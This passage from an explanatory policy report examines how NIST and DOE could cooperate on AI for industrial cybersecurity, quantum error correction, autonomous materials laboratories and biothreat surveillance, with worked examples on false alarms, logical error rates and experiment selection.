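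Diagnosis takes longer, because the contractor might be fixing a pump in the middle of the night. An agent can check the maintenance schedule, look for other machines the account has used, and compare the pump controller's current program with the last approved copy. If it finds no scheduled job and an altered program, it can look up the intruder's behavior in a catalog such as ATT&CK to work out what the intruder is likely to do next.

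For the repair, the agent might propose ending the session, disabling the password and restoring the approved program. Later, somebody has to close the security hole that let the attacker reach the controller. In the last step, a person at the utility reviews the evidence and the likely effect of each action, then approves all, some or none of them.

A security team might need hours to do by hand what an agent does in minutes. The human decision then becomes the slowest step, and managers will be tempted to remove it. Whether they can do so safely depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage a wrong repair would do.

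### The problem of false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a large utility records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
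| Harmless events | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine each alarm, the utility would need about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts to keep up. A perfect catch rate would add only one true alarm a day. Reducing the false alarm rate would help more, but it would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001% before about half the alarms were real.

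This is why diagnosis is a promising use for AI agents. If an agent examined all the alarms, correctly dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept 95% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 94 true ones would be left, which four analysts could handle in a day. The utility would miss six hostile events instead of one, but that may be acceptable because an intrusion usually leaves many traces and the analysts need to notice only some of them.

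The agent would make about 100 unnecessary repairs a day if the utility let it act without approval. A company judging such a product should ask for its false alarm rate on a normal day's traffic, because a detector that would be useless in practice can look excellent on a test set in which half the events are attacks.

### Why automatic repair is riskier in a power grid or water plant

In an office, most wrong repairs are a nuisance. If security software disconnects a laptop by mistake, its owner loses an hour before a technician reconnects it. In a water plant, the computer an agent disconnects may control a chlorine pump or show operators how full a tank is. If an agent disconnects a substation in a power grid, operators may be unable to monitor part of the network just when they need to balance it.

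Industrial equipment is also delicate. Many controllers have been running for decades, and their makers never expected anyone to scan or update them while they were operating. NIST's guide to the security of industrial control systems describes how a routine scan for devices on a network made a nine-foot robotic arm swing halfway around. In 2008, *The Washington Post* reported, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia unexpectedly caused a two-day reactor shutdown by updating a computer on the business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The safety system worked as designed, treating the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shutting down the reactor.

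Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Cybersecurity Dive that engineers have built their processes around machines that almost never fail and people who sometimes do. AI adds machines that fail fairly often, and not always in the ways people do. Lohn thinks critical infrastructure can still use AI, but he wants engineers to design for its mistakes, as they already do for human mistakes with speed bumps and cockpit alarms. Otherwise, he expects AI systems to do well in demonstrations but seldom be used in practice.

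A utility could let an agent disable a stolen password at once, because a person can easily restore it, but require approval for anything that changes a pump, valve or breaker. It could also test each repair on a digital twin of the plant first. Deciding which actions need approval takes knowledge of the particular plant. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told CyberScoop that technologists too often build such centers for one another and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. He said those people will have to answer to Congress if something goes wrong.

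### Can AI find and fix security flaws?

The best evidence concerns software flaws, not attacks in progress. In August 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams' systems looked for them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted and produced repairs for 11.

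Google DeepMind tried a similar approach outside a competition. In October 2025 it reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it, so this is evidence only for AI repair with human approval.

Models have become much stronger since then, but both results come from conditions that favor AI. The systems could read the source code, run tests and try again if a repair failed. A water utility often has no source code for its controllers and can't restart them whenever it likes. Neither result measures how well an agent detects an intruder in a working plant, which is closer to what NIST wants.

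Attackers have the same technology. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were using familiar methods faster and more cheaply, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped almost all of the attacks. Newsweek reported that on December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide. These reports make the center's work more urgent, but they also suggest that many utilities would gain more from prompt updates and better passwords than from an advanced agent.

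### The challenge on understanding software

NIST says its cybersecurity project aligns with "several" of the Genesis challenges on emerging threats, but doesn't name them. Of the nine challenges in that group, only "Software Understanding for National Security" is mainly about software. NIST may be defining the connection more broadly, since the other fields, such as nuclear security and space, also depend on secure computers.

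This is the software-checking challenge that DHS brought to the mission in July. Today experts do much of the checking by hand, often without the source code. DOE cites specialists' estimates that a mature set of tools would make analysts 10 to 100 times more capable but would take decades to build by traditional methods. DOE expects AI to shorten that to years. AI agents would break a large question into smaller ones, choose or write tools to answer each, and assemble the evidence.

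Some evidence supports this optimism. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs it found first. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. The proofs cover only particular properties, though, so a library with no memory errors can still let in anyone who has the right password.

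The DHS challenge would help analysts understand software such as a pump controller's, so they can find flaws before anyone exploits them, while the agents from NIST's MITRE center would respond after an attacker has got in. The analysts' findings would also make the agents' repairs safer, because an agent that restarts a controller must be able to predict what the pump will do next. DOE names itself, DHS and the Department of War as the agencies behind the challenge, and does not mention NIST. None of them has announced a plan to share tools or data with the center.

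## What could the agencies do together in quantum science?

In its August announcement, NIST named quantum science as an area for coordination with DOE but did not describe a quantum project. Both agencies employ quantum physicists and run programs in quantum computing and sensing, so there are many projects they could do together.

### The two quantum challenges

Two of the Genesis Mission's 33 challenges concern quantum technology. The Department of Energy does not mention NIST in its full description of either one.

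The first is "Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI". A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that solves a problem on a quantum computer. These algorithms are hard to invent because there are so many possible sequences and intuition is a poor guide to them. DOE wants AI to automate the work and turn a scientist's plain description of a problem into a program. It is looking for algorithms with a provable advantage, meaning there is a proof that a quantum computer would outperform an ordinary one at the task. DOE names no partner agency for this challenge.

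The second, "Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery and Use", covers computers, sensors and communication networks. DOE expects AI to correct errors as they happen, make sensors more sensitive and keep devices working as conditions drift. It cites its own research centers and the Department of War, which has experience moving quantum sensors from the laboratory into use. The White House also named DOE and the Department of War in its July summary.

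One expected benefit of the second challenge is better positioning, navigation and timing. NIST has an interest in this because it keeps the country's official civilian time. The challenge descriptions don't prevent NIST from taking part, but they give it no quantum task.

### Qubits and noise

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Measuring a qubit always gives 0 or 1, and the superposition determines how likely each result is. An exact description of 50 qubits can require about a quadrillion numbers, so ordinary computers struggle to simulate even systems this small. A quantum algorithm manipulates the qubits so that the contributions leading to wrong answers mostly cancel out before the final measurement.

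A qubit can be an atom held by lasers, an ion (a charged atom) held by electric fields, or a tiny superconducting circuit. Stray heat, a magnetic field or a slightly mistimed control pulse can change the state of any of these qubits, and physicists call this noise. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of error, a calculation with 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time. A calculation with 10,000 operations almost never does, and many useful problems in chemistry need millions of operations or more.

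Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. As Preskill (2026) explains in *Quantum error correction gets real*, engineers instead spread one "logical" qubit over many entangled physical qubits, whose states are linked so that none holds the information alone. Noise that affects a few neighboring qubits then can't reach the information.

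To find errors, the machine repeatedly measures whether groups of qubits agree, without measuring the value they store. A disagreement is a sign of a nearby error. A program called a decoder works out which errors most likely caused the disagreements. A computer that can keep calculating reliably in this way, despite errors in its parts, is called "fault-tolerant".

### How quickly error correction pays off

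For many codes, a simple approximation gives the error rate of the logical qubit:

p_L ≈ A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

- **p_L** is the probability of a logical error in one round of checks.
- **p** is the error rate of the physical operations.
- **p_th** is the threshold, the physical error rate below which a larger code helps.
- **d** is the code's distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without being noticed. It is an odd number here.
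- **A** is a constant that depends on the code, the noise and the decoder.

The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can cause a failure. A code of distance 5 can correct any two errors in a round, so a failure takes at least (5+1)/2 = 3. If errors are independent, the chance of three at once is proportional to p³.

Suppose A is 0.1 and the threshold is 1%. The table compares two machines that use the surface code, a common design that arranges 2d² − 1 qubits in a grid.

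| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical error rate if p = 0.1% | Logical error rate if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 5 | 49 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 7 | 97 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 160 |

Going from distance 5 to distance 7 roughly doubles the number of qubits. This cuts the error rate tenfold on the better machine but only halves it on the other. Above the threshold, adding qubits raises the error rate because the extra parts introduce more errors than the code can remove.

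Google Quantum AI tested this on a superconducting chip in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Each time the code distance increased by two, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14, reaching 0.143% per round at distance 7. If that trend continued, an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. The better machine in the table would reach the same error rate at distance 9, with 161 physical qubits.

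Small mistakes in measuring p therefore lead to large mistakes in predicting the logical error rate, which is a good reason to involve a measurement agency. If a company believes its physical error rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.2%, its logical error rate at distance 7 will be 16 times higher than it expects.

### Four uses of AI

The first use is **calibration**. Each qubit needs control pulses of the right frequency, strength and length, and the best settings drift. Engineers normally stop the computer to retune it, which would be a serious problem for a calculation that runs for days. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025), Sivak and colleagues at Google used an AI agent that made small changes to the settings while error correction was running, and kept the changes that reduced the number of detected errors. When the researchers introduced drift, the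 agent made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. It also improved on experts' manual tuning. However, the experiment used one small superconducting processor, and the evidence that the method works for larger codes comes from simulations.

AI can also do the **decoding**. Bausch and colleagues trained a neural network called AlphaQubit on simulated errors, then on data from a Google chip (*Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors*, 2024). It made about 30% fewer errors than a widely used fast decoder, and 6% fewer than a very accurate method that is too slow for practical use. AlphaQubit was also too slow for a superconducting computer, which produces new clues about every microsecond. If the decoder falls behind, the clues pile up and the calculation has to wait. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that a newer version could keep up for surface codes up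 to distance 11.

**Compiling** means translating an algorithm into the basic operations, or gates, that a quantum computer can carry out. This is harder than compiling for an ordinary computer. An ordinary program can check a number and skip the steps it doesn't need, but on a quantum computer the number may be in a superposition, so the circuit has to include the steps for every case. An ordinary program can also erase a temporary result, but a quantum program has to undo the steps that produced it, and the result takes up qubits until then.

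Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had language models propose circuits while a separate program checked and scored them. They tried eight tasks from fields such as chemistry, optimization and number theory. In seven, the search found circuits that needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known designs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it takes a lot of resources to run with error correction. The researchers counted gates and qubits rather than measuring running time because the circuits are meant for larger fault-tolerant machines than anyone has built. The method needs a reliable way to check each proposal, which is not available for every kind of quantum circuit.

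The eighth task, modular inversion, is the closest of the four examples to finding a new algorithm. Modular inversion means finding a number whose product with a given number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime. For example, 5 is the inverse of 3 for the prime 7, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The search found a new way to organize the calculation, which made a known classical method called divsteps practical on a quantum computer for the first time.

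Modular inversion is a step that takes a lot of computation in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much internet traffic. A more efficient version could therefore matter to NIST, which publishes standards for encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. But DOE's challenge asks for a new problem on which quantum computers have an advantage, and Gu and colleagues instead improved one part of a larger calculation.

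### What NIST could contribute

NIST has worked on quantum computing since before most companies in the field existed. In 1995 its physicists in Boulder, Colorado, demonstrated one of the first quantum logic gates, using a single trapped ion. David Wineland, who led the group, shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics for methods of measuring and controlling individual quantum systems.

Trapped ions are now among the leading types of qubit. The company Quantinuum used them to reach a record-low failure rate of one in 200,000 on its Helios processor (Hughes, 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction*). The result suggests that fault-tolerant computers may need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought.

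Atomic clocks use much of the same technology as quantum computers. In July 2025 NIST reported the most accurate clock yet, which keeps time by the vibrations of an aluminum ion. Aluminum is hard to cool and read directly with lasers, so the physicists pair it with a magnesium ion and transfer information between the two, much as a quantum computer does between qubits. The clock's estimated uncertainty is equivalent to an error of about one second in 57 billion years. An AI system that learned to correct drift in a quantum computer might also be useful in such a clock, but physicists would have to show that its corrections did not introduce new errors.

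NIST also makes detectors that register single photons, the smallest units of light. Networks that link quantum computers send information as photons, and engineers need to know how many are lost on the way. In 2023 NIST and its partners built a superconducting camera with 400,000 pixels that can detect light this faint. Other NIST researchers measure radio fields with a gas of highly excited atoms. Atoms of the same type are identical everywhere, so these sensors can contain their own reference and depend less on a chain of calibrations.

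Under an agreement with NIST, the nonprofit research institute SRI International is setting up a Quantum Manufacturing Engineering Center to speed up the manufacture of quantum components, according to a federal roundup, *Agency Announcements*. SRI and NIST have worked together since 2019, when they established a consortium for the quantum industry. The new center gives NIST another way to work on quantum technology without DOE.

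### What DOE could contribute

DOE's main advantage is scale. It has five national quantum research centers, and in its latest funding round it planned to give them $625 million over up to five years. Only $125 million of that came from the 2025 budget, and the rest depends on Congress.

The centers work on different problems. The one at Argonne is working on entanglement between qubits that are far apart, which a quantum network would need, according to UChicago News' *Quantum research centers led by Argonne and Fermilab renewed for five years*. The center at Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, studies why superconducting qubits lose information. Fermilab says the center aims to make a common type, the transmon, keep its quantum state for 10 milliseconds. The best transmons reported in 2025 kept theirs for a little over one millisecond. If an operation takes 50 nanoseconds,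 200,000 of them fit in 10 milliseconds.

The two agencies have worked together in this area before. NIST was an early partner in the Fermilab center. It has also built superconducting X-ray detectors for DOE light sources at Argonne and SLAC in California. The detectors measure the energy of each photon from the tiny bit of heat it produces.

Materials for transmon qubits would be a sensible place to start new work under the agreement. Part of the energy loss in these qubits comes from a thin layer of oxide on the metal surface. NIST could measure how quickly test circuits lose energy, and DOE could examine the oxide on the same samples at its X-ray facilities. Researchers could then train a model to predict energy loss based on the manufacturing steps, and use it to choose which samples to make next.

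The model might attribute to the oxide an effect that comes from a difference between laboratories, such as one refrigerator letting in more stray radiation than another. Measuring a few of the same chips at both agencies would help catch such errors. The agencies could also publish the data, including results from failed samples, so others could train models on them.

### DOE's plan for a fault-tolerant computer

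On June 22, 2026, six weeks before NIST announced the agreement, Trump signed an executive order on quantum technology. According to the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), the government intends to deliver at least one quantum computer for scientific discovery to a DOE facility. DOE launched its program, Quantum Genesis, the day after the order.

DOE aims to have a fault-tolerant computer that is useful for research by 2028. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World's First Scientifically...* (2026), divides the program into three parts:

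- **The Q Competition** asks companies to demonstrate systems with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds".
- **A national user facility** will give researchers access to several types of quantum computer, linked to DOE's supercomputers and the Genesis Mission's Platform.
- **Research on applications** will identify problems that a quantum computer could usefully solve.

The schedule is ambitious. At the error rates in Google's 2024 experiment, 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a million would need about 146,000 physical qubits. Better hardware or more efficient error-correcting codes could reduce that number considerably.

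DOE opened its quantum computer development competition in September. It plans to offer up to $215 million to American companies that reach certain milestones, according to *Energy launches quantum computer development competition* (Graham, 2026). In October it named eight scientific problems for judging the first machines, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* that DOE published no benchmarks for them. Without benchmarks, outsiders will struggle to tell how well a machine has done.

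DOE also announced $159 million for 12 larger research projects on October 8 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean advanced AI. Most of the projects are in other fields, such as fusion and geothermal energy, but at least two are for quantum research, and Fermilab leads one of those (Fermilab, 2026).

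Harvard leads the other, with $12 million. Its team will train AI models to learn which errors matter most for a particular scientific problem, then design codes and decoders for that problem. For example, a chemist who needs only an approximate answer may be able to tolerate some kinds of error and use fewer qubits. The team will test its designs on hardware at Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. DOE's funding call had asked for error correction tailored to specific applications, among other things, according to Quantum Computing Report.

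The project's leader, Mikhail Lukin, is also one of the researchers who used language models to design circuits. *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (Sweet, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We'll take all help." His partners include Cornell, three DOE laboratories, NVIDIA and Anthropic, but not NIST. DOE also did not mention NIST when it launched Quantum Genesis, and there is no public sign of a formal role for NIST in the program.

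### Who will test the quantum computers?

The executive order offers NIST a more promising opening. It requires the Secretary of Energy to set up a national center by December 19, 2026, that can accurately assess how well quantum computers perform. The secretary must consult the Secretaries of War and Commerce. The order does not name NIST, but NIST would be the natural source of advice within Commerce.

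Such a center's work would be difficult because companies use different types of qubit and often report different measures of quality. Good logical qubits also fail so rarely that testing them takes time. At one failure per million rounds, a laboratory would need about 100 million rounds to see 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. A superconducting machine that completes a round every microsecond could do this in under two minutes. A machine that needs a millisecond per round would take about 28 hours, and its settings could drift during the test.

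NIST could help define the tests and work out how much confidence to place in the results. DOE could provide the machines, the scientific problems and the supercomputers to check answers where that is still possible. An independent tester would be especially useful for the Q Competition, since companies will have a financial stake in the results.

The order also asks both departments for five-year plans on quantum sensing and networks. Commerce's plan should cover sensors that are ready for the market and more precise timing over quantum networks. DOE's should cover sensors for studying complex systems, as well as networks that connect several quantum computers. The plans overlap enough for the agencies to share some of the work, such as testing the photon detectors that both kinds of network need.

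None of this guarantees NIST a role. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency already runs a program to evaluate companies' quantum computers, and DOE could draw on that experience instead of NIST's. The order requires the Secretary of Energy only to consult Commerce, so DOE could also build the center at one of its own laboratories and staff it without NIST.

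## What could they do together in materials and biotechnology?

In July the White House named NIST among the agencies that will work on two Genesis Mission challenges, building autonomous laboratories and detecting biological threats. These overlap with materials and biotechnology, two of the three fields in the August agreement. The mission gives NIST no part in its challenges on quantum, the third field.

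### What the full challenge texts say about NIST

The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes a longer description of each challenge, and these give NIST a smaller role than the White House suggested. DOE's case for autonomous laboratories rests on its own user facilities and national laboratories and mentions no other agency. DOE wants to combine robots with real-time data analysis to produce more data for AI models and to make experiments easier to repeat.

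DOE also mentions only itself in the text on designing materials. The ultimate goal there is "inverse design", in which an engineer specifies the properties they want and AI works backward to a material that has them. DOE thinks that with AI, going from discovery to product could take between a few months and a few years, instead of years or decades.

In its text on biological threats, DOE gives NIST the task of defining the method for "verifiable synthesis screening". Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence, and NIST is to work out how others can confirm that these checks work. DOE does not give NIST a task in watching for outbreaks.

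Two more challenges concern biology, one about manufacturing with living cells and the other about predicting how organisms behave. DOE lists six agencies for the first and five for the second, and NIST is not among them. But NIST's agreement with the Office of Science covers biotechnology in general, so both organizations could still choose to work together on either challenge.

### How an autonomous laboratory chooses its next experiment

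Suppose a laboratory can vary five settings, such as the temperature and the share of each ingredient, and wants to try ten values of each. As NIST points out, testing every combination would take 100,000 experiments. An autonomous laboratory tries to find a good material with far fewer by repeating four steps:

1. A model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
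2. A rule uses the predictions and the uncertainties to choose one experiment.
3. A robot or an automated instrument carries it out.
4. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

The second step involves a compromise. A laboratory that always tests the candidate with the highest prediction will stay close to what it already knows. If it always tests the most uncertain one, it will learn a great deal about poor materials. A common rule, the upper confidence bound, takes both into account:

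score = predicted value + k × uncertainty

The researchers choose k, and a larger value makes the laboratory explore more. In the example below, k is 2 and the aim is to find the alloy that makes the strongest magnet, measured in tesla. Another laboratory has already tested alloy A, so the uncertainty about it is small.

| Alloy | First prediction | Score | Prediction after testing B | New score |
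|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.90 ± 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.10 ± 0.01 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.70 ± 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.95 ± 0.10 | 1.15 |

Although the model predicts a better result for A, the robot tests B first and measures 1.10 tesla. C has a similar composition, so the model raises its prediction for C too, which gives C the highest score. The robot tests C and measures 0.98 tesla. B is the best of the three, but a laboratory that relied only on the predictions would have chosen A.

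### CAMEO, a NIST system at a DOE facility

By 2020, NIST researchers had run a system of this kind, called CAMEO, at the SLAC synchrotron in California, one of DOE's X-ray light sources. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*. A measurement that can take an hour or more on an ordinary laboratory machine takes about 10 seconds at the synchrotron.

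The team was looking for a phase-change material, which can switch between a crystalline state, with its atoms in a regular pattern, and a disordered one. The two states reflect light differently, and rewritable discs use this difference to store data. The team used CAMEO to search for the alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium with the largest difference in optical bandgap between the two states. The optical bandgap is roughly the lowest energy of light that a material absorbs.

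Researchers at the University of Maryland made a wafer with 177 different compositions, and the team scanned the whole wafer with light before the run. CAMEO first mapped which crystal structures form at which compositions. Once that map was changing little, it searched the most promising region for the best material, favoring the boundaries between structures, where properties often change sharply. The researchers had built this knowledge into the software, along with a law of thermodynamics that limits how many structures can exist side by side, whereas a general-purpose rule such as the upper confidence bound ignores structure.

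In each cycle, CAMEO aimed the X-ray beam at a new spot on the wafer while a human expert worked out that spot's bandgap difference from the optical scans. After 19 cycles and about 10 hours, they had found an alloy with a difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for a standard material in rewritable DVDs. Measuring all 177 spots would have taken more than 90 hours. The team also built memory devices from the new alloy. These could hold up to 50% more distinct levels than devices made from the standard material, and they still worked after 30,000 cycles.

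CAMEO automated only part of the work. People made the samples, and the 10 hours do not include the time spent on that or on the optical scans. The expert also had to analyze data in every cycle.

The live run was probably lucky too. When Kusne and colleagues simulated 100 reruns on the same data, CAMEO came within 1% of the best alloy in its first 20 measurements only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the standard rule. CAMEO's largest lead over the standard rule was about 35 measurements, 25 of which came from using the optical scans. The NIST team's estimate that CAMEO cuts experiment time tenfold fits the live run, but other users would probably save less time on average.

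The work still combined the two agencies' strengths well, with NIST's algorithm choosing the measurements and DOE's synchrotron making them. It is also an example of joint work the agencies could do without the agreement.

### Autonomous laboratories since CAMEO

Other groups have automated more of the work. *Materials Informatics* (2026), a review of the field, describes AMASE, a system that maps crystal structures on its own by continually comparing theory with measurements. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* covers a solar cell laboratory that varied ten manufacturing settings and made cells that convert more than 23% of the light's energy into electricity. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced AI agents that carry out a complex type of materials simulation from start to finish (*Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate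 discovery of new materials*).

The robots still need people to fix them, as the title of an article by Sisson (2026) suggests: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), AI now predicts materials far faster than anyone can make them, and automation has not changed the overall pace of synthesis much.

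The government is paying for many more of these laboratories. On October 8, 2026, DOE chose four projects led by national laboratories to develop robotics and automation for research (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*, 2026). The same day, SLAC (2026) said it would lead a Genesis project on autonomous discovery of catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions. DOE's laboratories also plan to develop autonomous laboratories with three Japanese institutions.

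The NSF test beds that Kratsios's office announced in July are "programmable cloud laboratories" that will form a national network. Penn State leads one of the 20 teams, with $20 million over four years. The White House plans to let scientists run and replicate experiments remotely, which will work only if the same experiment gives the same result in different laboratories. That is a measurement problem, and a good reason to include NIST.

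### The A-Lab dispute

It can be hard to check what an autonomous laboratory has made, as a disagreement over results from the A-Lab at DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows. Unlike CAMEO, the A-Lab makes its own samples. Robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product with X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with the one expected from the target compound to determine whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't.

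In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Just over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They had reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials were new.

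Their main objection concerns disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms randomly occupy the same kind of site. Prediction software usually gives each element its own fixed position, so it may list an ordered version of a known mixture as a new compound. The ordered version would be new if someone made it, but a chemist has to show that its atoms are ordered. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

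X-rays can often settle the question because ordering can add peaks to the pattern. But if two elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the chemist needs another method. Software that checks the data only for its target compound is likely to report a match. Leeman and colleagues also argued that a laboratory should always check whether known compounds could explain its data.

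Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, first replied in a LinkedIn post. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he acknowledged gaps in the work and said A-Lab still needed human scientists. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) replied formally in January 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They had reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

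The correction defends A-Lab's chemistry better than its discoveries. The team counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so A-Lab may have made 36 of its targets without discovering any new compounds. The review that covers the solar cell laboratory still repeats the original claim that A-Lab made 41 new compounds.

### How often do predicted materials form?

A-Lab took its targets from a database of predicted compounds, and those predictions are often wrong. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc.

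| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered compound | 11 |
| A mixture of other materials | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the six in the first row were clearly new compounds. The team tried only one method, so some of the other targets might form by a different one. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15 candidates.

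Poor labels also caused problems. One of the six, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was already in the standard catalog of known crystal structures, but another database still marked it as "theoretical". An autonomous laboratory that relied on that database would have reported the compound as a discovery. The researchers found the original reports on this compound and two others only after a more thorough literature search.

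### What NIST could add to an autonomous laboratory

**Calibration** is the most obvious contribution. In the magnet example, suppose the robot's instrument reads 10% low. It would measure B at 0.99 tesla instead of 1.10. The team couldn't detect the error from the robot's data alone, so it would choose A, which the other laboratory had correctly measured at 1.00 tesla.

A laboratory can detect a faulty instrument by measuring a reference material, whose properties are already known. NIST certifies such materials, including magnetic samples and powders with X-ray peaks at precisely known angles. If a laboratory measured one after every 20 samples, about 5% of its measurements would be checks, and it would catch a faulty instrument before more than 20 results were affected. These checks are especially useful when robots work overnight, because robots detect only the problems they are programmed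 to check for, while human scientists sometimes notice that a machine is behaving oddly.

NIST could also prepare **test samples for the analysis software**. Leeman and colleagues judged in 2024 that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. AI has improved greatly since then, and the best way to test whether it is now reliable would be to give each laboratory samples whose structure only NIST knows. Some should be disordered versions of compounds that the software predicts to be ordered. DOE could then use its X-ray and neutron sources to confirm the difficult cases.

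Better records would help too. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what the software ordered, what happened to the sample, and what the instrument measured. If a furnace set to 900°C reaches only 870°C and the recipe fails, a model trained only on the settings will learn that the recipe fails at 900°C. Chemists also often leave important details out of their published recipes, so models trained on the literature lack those details.

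NIST has some experience with such records at its neutron research center in Maryland. *TASCopilot* (2026) describes an AI assistant for neutron experiments that tracks where its information comes from. The developers tried it in a live experiment at the center in August 2026 and compared the results with a 2017 reference measurement of the same material. They could do this because the center had kept the 2017 data, which anyone can download.

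The agencies could begin with a simple trial in which NIST sends identical samples to DOE's autonomous laboratories and NSF's 20 teams, then compares the results. If the laboratories disagreed by 5%, nobody could trust a model trained on their combined data to find a 2% improvement. NIST often runs comparisons like this for laboratories run by people, but neither NIST nor DOE has announced one for the Genesis Mission.

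### How sequencing can reveal an unusual organism

Biotechnology researchers have a similar problem. They have to combine genetic, clinical and environmental data from many sources before they can tell whether something unusual is happening. For the challenge on biological threats, they also need to recognize organisms that may not resemble any known pathogen.

The genetic data come largely from metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. A standard medical test looks for one organism or a short list of them, so it can miss a new one. With metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory might take wastewater from a city, extract the DNA and RNA, and read millions of short fragments. Most will come from ordinary gut bacteria. Software compares the fragments with databases of known genomes, counts how many come from each organism, and checks whether the counts are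 normal for that city and season.

Some fragments match nothing in the databases. The software joins overlapping fragments into longer sequences, and an AI model can then look for faint similarities to known families of viruses or bacteria. This may show what kind of organism the fragments came from, but not whether it makes anyone ill.

The other data help answer that question. Suppose an unknown virus turns up in a city's wastewater two weeks in a row. It could be a harmless plant virus from food. But health officials have good reason to investigate if the city's hospitals also report more pneumonia patients than usual who test negative for the common causes, and laboratories find the same sequence in samples from those patients. Similar sequences from other cities could show where the virus appeared first.

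The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would contribute its surveillance programs, and DOE would contribute its secure computers and specialists in analyzing genetic data. NIST could make the data from different laboratories comparable.

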